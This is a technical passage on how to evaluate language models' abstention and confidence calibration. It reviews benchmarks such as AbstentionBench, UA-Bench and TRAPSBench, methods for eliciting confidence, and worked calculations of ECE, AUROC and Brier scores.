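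The distortion can be much worse if the judge makes different mistakes with different models. Suppose two models each abstain on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions. The first often puts its doubts at the end of a long reply, and the judge overlooks 12 of its abstentions. The second adds stock caveats to definite answers, and the judge counts 12 of those answers as abstentions. The judge labels 88% of each model's replies correctly but reports recall of 48% for the first and 72% for the second. This is the extreme case, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B differ by only three points in average recall on AbstentionBench, so a far milder imbalance could reverse their order.

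GPT-4o, a larger judge, did not solve the problem. It agreed with the human labels 89% of the time, and its abstention labels were wrong less often, but it missed more of the real abstentions. The judge's prompt may also introduce a bias because it includes a label for whether the question calls for abstention. Although the prompt includes a warning that this label can be noisy, a judge that relied on it would tend to find abstentions on questions that call for them and overlook them on others, which would inflate both recall and precision.

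Evaluators can correct for judge error by marking a sample of each model's replies by hand. If the judge detects a share *s* of a model's real abstentions and mislabels a share *f* of its definite answers as abstentions, and the measured recall is *m*, the true recall is (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). In the first example, (0.68 − 0.09)/(0.83 − 0.09) gives the true recall of 80%. Each model needs its own values of *s* and *f*, because shared values would miss differences in judge error between models, which distort the results most. Evaluators can also replace the judge in the version of Kirichenko and colleagues' test in Inspect Evals, the UK government's open library of evaluations.

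### Results by scenario and size

Kirichenko and colleagues tested twenty models from 2024 and early 2025. Recall varied more between datasets than between models. It was almost perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, and close to zero on MediQ, which removes all the information about a patient and then asks a multiple-choice medical question. Questions with false premises or missing context also caused persistent trouble.

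Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 74% compared with 70%, and its recall was 68% compared with 66%. The 70B version had lower recall than both, at 64%. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, 71%, ahead of GPT-4o and other models that were probably much larger. Reasoning training lowered recall in the two models that allowed a direct comparison.

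There is little evidence on newer models. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists AbstentionBench figures for three models from late 2025 but gives little detail about how they were measured. The table shows abstention recall from Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* and its companion pages for QAQA, BBQ, Known Unknowns and KUQ Controversial.

| Dataset | Reason to abstain | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
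|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | Mathematical problem altered to have no answer | 68% | 62% | 62% |
| QAQA | False premise | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| BBQ | Missing context | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Known Unknowns | Nobody knows the answer | 96% | 100% | 83% |
| KUQ Controversial | Subjective | 93% | 86% | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 14 to 53 unanswerable questions per dataset, so differences of a few points mean little. The broad pattern matches the older results, with unknowable questions near the top and false premises near the bottom. The mathematics row is the most informative. According to Wizwand, these models solved 96% to 100% of the answerable problems and never wrongly abstained, yet they gave definite answers to about a third of the problems that had none.

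### Flawed questions and limited models

Abstention recall doesn't record why a model abstained, although the reason determines what the model should do next. If the question lacks a fact, the model should ask the user for it. If the question is sound but too hard, the model should look something up, use a calculator or pass the problem to someone else. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, ACL, July 2026; a different team from the one behind MASK) tests whether models can tell these situations apart. Its benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions from six existing datasets.

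The flawed questions include mathematical problems with a condition removed and questions with no objective answer, such as what people born deaf hear when they think. The answerable questions are deliberately hard, and include olympiad mathematics and research questions that normally require a web search, which the models had to attempt without one. A model must answer, declare that the question has no unique answer, or declare that the question is sound but beyond its ability. Because this last category depends on the model, if a model fails to answer an answerable question correctly, the researchers count it as a question the model should have declared beyond its ability.

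The scores below are percentages. "Flawed" and "own limit" are F1 scores for the two declarations, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Model | Knowledge: right | Flawed | Own limit | Mathematics: right | Flawed | Own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 78 | 67 | 38 | 82 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 74 | 67 | 63 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 72 | 29 | 90 | 58 | 71 |
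| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 70 | 4 | 54 | 73 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 18 | 73 | 53 | 79 | 70 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 14 | 68 | 41 | 80 | 68 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the 18 models on both kinds of task, but GPT-4o was better at making both declarations. Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at spotting flawed questions and much worse at admitting their own limits. The first half of that conclusion is too favorable, because their formula gives the two groups of questions equal weight. A model that called every question flawed would therefore have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 67. Qwen3-8B scored 70 and 4 on the knowledge questions, close to the 67 and 0 that such a model would get.

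The two versions of Qwen3-235B solved about the same share of the mathematical problems, but the reasoning version never correctly identified a problem as beyond its ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training leads a model to treat every problem as solvable, so it attributes its failures to the question. A score of 0 doesn't prove this, because the model would also score 0 if it gave a wrong answer each time.

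Their examples do include models that misidentified why they couldn't answer. One question was which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has an answer, but models that didn't know it called the question vague. Another problem compares how fast Marissa and Ruiz make chocolates but doesn't include how much either makes. Models introduced algebraic symbols for the missing amounts, got stuck, and concluded that the problem was too hard for them.

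UA-Bench largely avoids the grading problem, because models choose from fixed labels that a simple program can read. In a hand check of 100 outputs, the program read every label correctly. But the prompt tells the model that a question may be flawed, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would notice a flaw unprompted.

Ren and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematical problems that included some with missing conditions and some that were too hard for it. Its score for admitting its own limits in mathematics rose from 23 to 54, with no loss of accuracy. When they trained it only on answerable problems, its score for spotting flawed ones fell from 69 to 21. A model may therefore do badly on this kind of test because its training included no incomplete problems, which is fairly easy to fix.

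### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) presents a newer measure, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, which scores several kinds of behaviour at the limits of a model's knowledge. In the terms used here, it measures judgment rather than honesty, because it doesn't check what the model believes. The test has 3,000 questions in four equal groups: invented people, places and works; events after the model's training; true but obscure facts; and short documents with one value blanked out.

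The quotient combines three scores. Restraint is the share of replies that abstain or hedge. Avoidance of false claims is the share that are not unhedged errors. The calibration score covers only questions the model answers without hedging. The weights are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, which Şenol and colleagues acknowledge are a value judgment. They ran the test on fourteen models in August 2026, with reasoning switched off.

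| Model | Restraint | Avoids false claims | Calibration | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The separate scores show differences that a single abstention rate does not. GPT-5.4-mini seldom abstains but gives fairly informative confidence, while Gemma 4 31B abstains more often but gives poor confidence.

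As a paired control, Şenol and colleagues restored the missing value in 259 of the documents and asked the same questions again. Across all the models, 96.6% of replies withheld an answer when the value was missing, 99.2% were correct when it was present, and 95.8% of pairs met both conditions. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 restored questions correctly, so trouble reading documents can't explain its low quotient.

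How well a model noticed gaps in a document did not predict how well it noticed gaps in its own knowledge. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first of the fourteen models on the blanked-out documents and tenth on invented people and things, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on the documents and first on the invented people and things. But fourteen models are too few to show that the two skills are independent.

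The other three groups of questions have no paired control, which is a serious gap. A model that always abstained would score perfectly on restraint and on avoiding false claims. Its quotient would be undefined because it would have no answers to calibrate, but if it abstained 2,999 times and gave one right answer with 100% confidence, its quotient would be almost exactly 1. The restraint score also penalises knowledge, since the models answered 24% of the obscure questions correctly without hedging, and each of those answers lowered the score.

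The automatic grading also favoured the Claude models. Two people labelled 560 replies by hand and agreed closely. Compared with their labels, the program that labelled the full set underestimated restraint by 14 points on average, but the error was about 12 points smaller for the Claude models than for the rest. The four Claude models still took the top four places under the human labels, but the published scores probably exaggerate their lead.

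### How unanswerable questions go wrong

Deleting the context doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues considered a version of Natural Questions, a set of real web searches, in which the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer. They dropped it because models could answer many of the questions without any passage. For example, a model doesn't need a passage to answer who wrote *Hamlet*. In multiple-choice questions, the options can also hint at the deleted text. An evaluator can check for these problems by forcing several models to answer the incomplete versions. If they choose the original answer much more often than chance, it is still too easy to get without the deleted text.

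Other questions become answerable over time. AbstentionBench takes its questions about recent events from the regularly updated FreshQA set, and labels a question unanswerable if its answer changed between the October and December 2024 editions. A model released in late 2025 may have learned the December answer. According to Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA*, Gemini 3 abstained on only 20% of the questions labelled unanswerable and GPT-5.2 on 36%, while the older Llama 3.1 8B had abstained on 95% of them. The newer models' lower rates are more likely due to outdated labels than to much worse judgment.

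Unanswerable questions can also contain cues unrelated to the missing fact, such as the stray "she" in the baker problem. After deletion, one GPQA question begins, "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" The documents in Şenol and colleagues' test mark the missing value with the word "REDACTED" in brackets, which may account for much of the 96.6% success rate. Documents that never mentioned the value would make the test harder and closer to ordinary use.

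The answer format can also be a cue. The dataset Abstain-QA lists "I don't know" among its multiple-choice options. *Abstain-R1* (2026) removes that option before testing, on the grounds that including it makes every question formally answerable. An evaluator can look for cues by training a simple text classifier to predict which questions are unanswerable from surface features such as length and pronouns. If the classifier succeeds, a model could do the same without any judgment. Deleting an irrelevant sentence from the answerable version of each pair makes the two versions look more alike.

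Models may have seen the questions in training. All of AbstentionBench is public, and Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the training data for the Tülu models includes part of CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, so those models had trained on similar examples of when to abstain. A model that has seen the original, complete problem may instead fill in the missing information from memory and answer. In its reasoning on the ladder problem, s1.1 guessed that the ladder was 5 metres long because that length is common in such exercises. Writing new problems, or at least changing the numbers and names before deleting anything, reduces both risks. Keeping some of the pairs private lets the evaluator check later whether a model's improvement extends beyond the published ones.

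## Finding out how sure the model is

Once the questions are ready, the evaluator needs an estimate of the model's confidence in each answer. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of getting one, but most methods fall into six kinds. In the table, a call is one request to the model.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The reply's text | None, or one short call | What the model says about its answer |
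| Token probability | Probabilities behind the text | None | How predictable the exact wording was |
| True-or-false check | Probabilities, or text alone if repeated | One short call or more | The model's verdict on an answer put in front of it |
| Agreement across samples | The reply's text | Several full calls | How stable the answer is |
| Option to abstain | The reply's text | One call to force a guess after an abstention | A yes-or-no decision |
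| Classifier on activations | The model's internal state | Little, after training on labelled examples | Whether the internal state differs between the labelled groups |

### How each method works

The simplest method is to ask for a percentage. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the evaluator shows the model the question and its own full response, then asks for a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Asking for the answer and the number together saves a call. The number is often near the top of the scale. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence averaged 99.5% on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, but it got only 76% right. The number also depends on the wording of the request, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language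 Models* (2026), so it is worth trying at least two.

An evaluator can estimate how sure a model is from its token probabilities, which the model already computes as it writes. Tokens are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next one. The evaluator takes the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and usually calculates their geometric mean, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is 0.405 and the geometric mean is its cube root, 0.74. Not every company provides these probabilities. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could get them for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

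The main weakness of token probabilities is that they measure uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model that is sure of the capital of Australia may still split its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", which makes it look less sure than it is. A reasoning model can instead look too sure, because once its working has reached a figure, it is very likely to copy that figure into the answer, even if the figure is wrong.

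For a true-or-false check, the evaluator shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token for "true". This method, from Kadavath and colleagues, is usually called P(True). An evaluator without access to probabilities can ask repeatedly and count how often the model answers "true". Whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

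To measure agreement, which doesn't require the model to assess itself, the evaluator asks the same question several times with the model's randomness setting above zero and records the share of replies that give the most common answer. If the replies are free text, the evaluator first groups them by meaning. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely the replies are spread over these groups. If *p* is the share of replies in a group, the entropy H is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all groups. H is 0 when every reply means the same thing. Voss converts H to a confidence score with 1 − H/log₂ N, where N is the number of replies.

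Agreement among a model's answers can be misleading, because the model may make the same mistake every time. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes only a handful of clear inconsistencies. But it also describes cases in which chatbots presented outdated information as current, a mistake that a chatbot can repeat consistently.

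An option to abstain is easy to add, but it shows only whether the model answered, not how sure it was. If the instruction is just to say "I don't know" when uncertain, the model also has to choose its own threshold. Zong and colleagues gave models this instruction on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. They then forced a guess after each abstention. GPT-5 mini had abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on 53% of those it would have got right. Without the forced guesses, its low error rate on the questions it chose to answer would have suggested good judgment.

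Finally, an evaluator with access to a model's internals can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question). The probe might learn to separate right answers from wrong ones, or answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It needs labelled examples, and it may learn a surface difference between the two groups that is unrelated to what the model knows.

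### Ten samples of one question

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times for the heating value of coal coke. This question comes from AA-Omniscience, and its answer is 24.8. The model states 90% confidence each time. The replies below are invented.

| Reply | Times given | Share after grouping by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | 2 | 40%, with the next two rows |
| "24.8 million Btu" | 1 | |
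| "About 24.8 per ton" | 1 | |
| "26.0" | 3 | 30% |
| "28.0" | 2 | 20% |
| "25.2" | 1 | 10% |

A program that compared the exact text would pick 26.0 as the most common answer. After grouping answers with the same meaning, 24.8 is the most common and agreement is 40%. The semantic entropy is 1.85 bits out of a maximum of 3.32, which gives a confidence score of 0.44.

Here the evaluator can tell that 90% is too high without knowing the answer, because the four figures are incompatible and at most four of the ten replies can be right. But 40% is a rough estimate, because with ten samples the model's true rate of answering 24.8 could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

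The two signals can also disagree in the other direction. If the model had learned a wrong figure, it might answer 28.0 all ten times and state 60% confidence. Agreement would then be 100%, and the stated confidence would be the better warning of the error.

### Which signals predict errors best

Researchers usually compare signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows Voss's results on TableBench, a set of 836 hard questions about tables. To measure agreement across formats, Voss gave the model the same table in four file formats and compared its answers. The two sampling methods used five replies.

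| Model | Stated percentage | True-or-false check | Agreement across formats | Agreement across samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

For all three models, checking whether the answer stayed the same worked better than asking the model about it. Gemini's true-or-false verdicts were worse than chance. However, sampling replaces a single reply with the majority answer, which raised Llama's accuracy from 33% to 42%, so part of sampling's advantage in AUROC may come from judging different answers. On the easier Wikipedia questions, Gemini's stated percentage (0.81) did better than agreement across formats (0.78).

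Reasoning models show a different pattern. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They combined agreement and the stated percentage by taking their plain average.

| Subject | Stated percentage, 1 sample | Stated percentage, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
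|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Other sciences | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

On average, the stated percentage was a slightly better signal than agreement at the same number of samples, and combining them over two samples beat either one over eight. Using fewer samples saves compute, since each sample from a reasoning model includes a full chain of working. However, agreement was the better signal on AIME competition problems and law questions.

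The difference may arise because a reasoning model already tries and discards several solutions within a single reply, so asking the question repeatedly adds less. In support of this, Del and colleagues found that agreement was a much weaker signal when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, even when the total amount of text was the same.

In a smaller comparison, no method was clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with being right (0.31, compared with 0.21 for the stated percentage and 0.19 for the true-or-false check), but the stated percentage was better for choosing which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, any of these differences could be due to chance. On 50 AIME problems, the model gave a readable percentage only three times.

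None of the three comparisons includes a leading model of 2026. A sensible default is to sample at least two answers, ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and average that percentage with the rate at which the answers agree. The next step is to check, on a few hundred questions with known answers, whether this works for the model being tested.

### Predicting the unpredictable

A model may have a usable signal and not act on it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this with questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The prompt tells the model to act as an analyst, who can give the client a prediction with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. The search tool can't return information about the future,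 so the right action is to decline.

Twelve models from several developers each faced 40 share-price cases, all dated after their training cutoffs.

| What the model saw | How often it answered |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

To test whether the panel persuaded the models because it contained useful information or merely because it looked professional, Aggarwal replaced its numbers with mutually consistent ones from an earlier date. On a separate set of 24 market events, the models answered 37.6% of the time with a genuine panel and 36.8% with one in which every number was false. They answered 24.5% of the time in what Aggarwal calls the "no panel" condition, which still showed the price and two indicators.

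Results varied widely between models. The three Claude models answered 1.4% of the time at baseline and 40.3% with either full panel, and they account for roughly three-quarters of the average rise. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B rose only from 0% to between 4% and 17%. Three other models answered almost every time whatever they saw, and four never answered, although one of these mostly produced unreadable output. The rates also depended heavily on the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12.5% of the time with the genuine panel on these questions, but 86% on a set that covered cryptocurrency, sport and weather.

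The models could read the panels. When the data settled a question, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, they never declined to answer in 864 attempts and were right 99.9% of the time. They could also identify the unpredictable questions. When a one-paragraph instruction told them to classify the question before acting, they called 90% of the full-panel cases unpredictable and then answered fewer than 1% of those. Overall, the instruction reduced the answering rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, and almost all the remaining answers came from cases the models hadn't classified as unpredictable. A paragraph of the same length telling them to be thorough and diligent reduced the rate only to 47.6%.

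In another test, six open models estimated their own predictive edge. With the best cutoff, these estimates separated answerable from unpredictable questions with 84% accuracy, compared with 68% for the models' own decisions. The gap is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because the 68% counts every web search as a mistake. Leaving searches out raises it to 74%.

The headline figure of 54% can mislead because it counts any call as a commitment, even one at 50%. If only calls at least 15 points from 50% count, the figure is 7.5%. The average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 points with the question alone to 7.7 with the full panel. So most of these models gave the client an answer close to "it could go either way", which is less alarming than "commit" suggests. The calls were still less accurate than answering 50% every time, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

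The instruction may also have worked partly as a hint. In pilot runs, just labelling one option "unknowable" suppressed the effect. In the sets on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, every unpredictable question was about the future and every answerable one about the present, so a model could have separated them by tense. The result is good evidence that models can apply the distinction when prompted, but weaker evidence of how well they would handle harder cases.

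Aggarwal also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. After this training, the model answered none of the 40 share-price questions. But when the required output format left no room for reasoning, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 89% to between 46% and 78%, depending on the training run. Evaluators who ask for only a decision and a percentage may therefore change the behaviour they want to measure.

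### Videos without an outcome

Aggarwal inferred the models' judgment from what they wrote. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, also looked for it in the models' activations. They used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of an answerable and an unanswerable problem, each with a video and a question. In 202 pairs, the unanswerable version has a wall that hides the outcome. In 500, it shows an unpredictable process, such as tumbling dice, and stops before the end. In the other 702, it keeps the video intact but changes the question to one with no answer, such as the weight of the colour red.

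They tested 16 vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text. Their score multiplies accuracy on the answerable versions by the difference between the abstention rates on the two versions, so a model that always or never abstains scores zero. The best score was 0.29 out of 1 when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. They then told the models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table gives percentages for three pairs of models with reasoning on and off.

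| Model | Right on answerable versions, no instruction | Abstained on unanswerable versions, no instruction | Abstained on unanswerable versions, with instruction | Abstained on answerable versions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 63 | 49 | 78 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 65 | 34 | 63 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 70 | 10 | 57 | 1.4 |
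| GPT-5, reasoning off | 64 | 12 | 66 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 66 | 29 | 74 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70 | 38 | 66 | 2.8 |

The instruction raised abstention on the unanswerable versions by 28 to 54 points and hardly changed it on the answerable ones. These models could evidently tell many of the unanswerable versions from the answerable ones but didn't indicate this unless prompted. For Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, however, the instruction raised abstention on the answerable versions from 3% to 26%.

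The effect of reasoning differed between model families. Without the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly more often with reasoning on, Qwen3-VL did so less often, and GPT-5 did so about as rarely as with reasoning off. With the instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained correctly more often than the other version, which suggests that it detected the problem at least as well but mentioned it less readily. The two versions were trained differently, so reasoning alone may not explain the difference. Of about 100 unwarranted answers from the reasoning version, 24% had reasoning traces that expressed doubt the final answer left out. Nearly all the unwarranted answers from the six models examined this way described things the video didn't show.

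To test whether the models internally represented a problem as unanswerable, Pramono and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, to separate the answerable from the unanswerable versions. A probe trained and tested on the same kind of problem separated them perfectly from the first layer. This is weak evidence, because the probe could simply be detecting a visible difference, such as a wall across the picture. They therefore trained each probe on one kind of problem and tested it on another, and AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 over twelve combinations. It was about as high when they used only problems on which the model had failed to abstain.

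The 0.91 is optimistic because it is the best result of the twelve combinations, and for each combination they chose the best of 37 layers by its test result. The average was nearer 0.8, still well above chance, and two other open models gave similar results. Text models may have such signals too. Aggarwal reports that Sun and colleagues (2026) used activations to predict whether a model needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, well above what the model's written reasoning achieved.

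A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether Qwen3-VL-8B uses it, Pramono and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's activations for unanswerable and answerable versions, then added that difference to its activations while it answered questions about answerable ones. Abstention rose from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% when it didn't. The signal can therefore affect the answer, but the ordinary prompt seems to block that effect in this model. The prompt partly blocked the effect in Gemma and didn't block it in LLaVA, the third model tested. The researchers acknowledge that the added difference might represent a general tendency to hedge rather than a recognition that evidence is missing.

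### What the evaluation should credit

An evaluator has to decide whether to judge a model by its internal signal, its stated confidence, or its behavior, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Qwen3-VL-8B would do fairly well if judged by its internal signal, but it abstained on only 28% of the unanswerable versions, or 39% with the instruction. In Aggarwal's test, the models' stated probabilities were mostly cautious, but their decisions to answer were not.

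Epistemic judgment includes acting on what one can tell about whether a conclusion is warranted, so the main score should credit what the model does when given the prompt its users will have. A stated confidence percentage should also count if someone will act on it. For example, if a system discards every answer below 80% confidence, the percentage determines what the user sees, so an evaluator should test the model and the cutoff together.

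An internal signal can help developers find out what went wrong, but it shouldn't raise the score, because it doesn't help a user who sees only a confident wrong answer. If a probe that works on new kinds of question can detect that evidence is missing, a developer can try to get the model to say so by changing the prompt or training it further. If the probe can't detect this, the model may not represent the gap, and permission to say "I don't know" is less likely to help. Evaluators without access to activations can roughly diagnose the same problem by running every question with and without an instruction to abstain.

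## Computing competence and judgment as separate numbers

Once an evaluator has a forced answer to every question and a confidence for each answer, forced accuracy is enough to measure competence. It is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Measuring judgment takes at least two numbers, one for calibration and one for discrimination. The calculations can be illustrated with three invented models. Each must answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right.

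| Model | Confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every question | 60 of 100 |
| B | 85% on 65 questions, 1 in 7 (about 14%) on the other 35 | 55 of the 65, and 5 of the 35 |
| C | 60% on every question | 60 of 100 |

Model B is much more useful than the other two, because 30 of its 40 errors are among the 35 answers to which it assigns low confidence. A leaderboard of forced accuracy would still rank all three models equally, at 0.60.

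### Calibration error

To calculate *expected calibration error* (ECE), the evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Let N be the total number of answers. For each bin k, let nₖ be the number of answers in it, aₖ the share that are right and cₖ their average confidence. Then

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.60, so its ECE is 0.30. C's confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. B's answers fall into two bins. In the first, confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 55/65, or 0.846. In the second, confidence and accuracy are both 1/7, so only the first bin contributes to B's ECE, which is 0.65 × 0.0038, or about 0.003.

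Some current models behave rather like A. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how AI agents answer questions, found that the models it tested routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range, while Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over a wider one.

The choice of bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model's confidence is 81% on 50 questions, all of which it gets right, and 89% on another 50, of which it gets 35 right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall in one bin where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.19.

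Models also tend to use only a few confidence values, which leaves most bins nearly empty. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, prompted six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. The ECE of such a model mostly reflects one or two bins, so it helps to publish the number of answers in each bin.

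Some benchmarks square the gaps before averaging them, then take the square root. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of theorem proving, writes out this root-mean-square (RMS) version:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − cₖ)² )

With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. If half a model's answers are perfectly calibrated and the other half are 40 percentage points overconfident, the ECE is 0.20 and the RMS error is 0.28. For A, whose answers all share one bin, both are 0.30.

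### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

To calculate AUROC, the evaluator compares the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one. A pair counts as 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence and as ½ if the two are equal:

AUROC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Each of the three models has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For A and C every pair is a tie, so both have an AUROC of 0.5. For B, pairing the 55 right answers at 85% with the 30 wrong ones at 14% gives 1,650 wins. Another 700 pairs are ties, and the remaining 50 are losses. Counting each tie as half a win, B's AUROC is (1,650 + 350)/2,400, or 0.83.

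Training can improve a language model's score on this measure. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that one model's AUROC for judging its own answers was 0.60 before training, and that all the models reached about 0.75 afterward. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so B's AUROC would still be 0.83 if B halved every confidence it gave.

Someone deploying a model usually wants to know how many errors remain if it answers only when it is fairly sure. A curve of error rate against coverage gives this directly. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, keeps the top share, and calculates

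error rate at a given coverage = wrong answers kept / answers kept

| Coverage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| 80% | 40% | 29% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Lowering coverage below 65% doesn't reduce B's error rate any further, because B gives all 65 of those answers the same confidence and the evaluator can only choose among them at random. Averaged over every level of coverage, the error rate is 0.40 for A and C and 0.20 for B. A model that ranked all 60 of its right answers above its wrong ones would average 0.09.

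The curves of two models can cross. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four small open models on 5,000 trivia questions, using token probabilities to measure confidence. Gemma 2 9B got 62.7% right and Llama 3 8B Instruct got 58.4%. When each model kept only the half of its answers it was most confident in, Llama was right 82.8% of the time and Gemma 80.1%. Errors in the automatic marking may account for that 2.7-point gap, but they are less likely to explain why Llama gained 24 points and Gemma only 17.

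These curves assume that the evaluator picks the cutoff after seeing the results. A model that decides for itself whether to answer also needs to be calibrated. A penalty of L = 3 sets the confidence threshold at 0.75. At that threshold, A would answer every question, B would answer the 65 it should, and C would answer none.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* covers calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared distance between the confidence in each answer and the result:

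Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so A scores (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81)/100 = 0.33. C scores 0.24 and B about 0.127.

The score breaks into three parts. Take a group of answers that all have confidence c, of which a share *a* are right. Their average squared distance is *a*(1 − c)² + (1 − *a*)c², which rearranges to (c − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). The model can bring (c − *a*)² down to zero by stating the group's true accuracy. It can reduce *a*(1 − *a*) only by sorting its answers into groups whose accuracy is closer to 0 or 1. Averaging over all the groups, with *a* now standing for overall accuracy, gives

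Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

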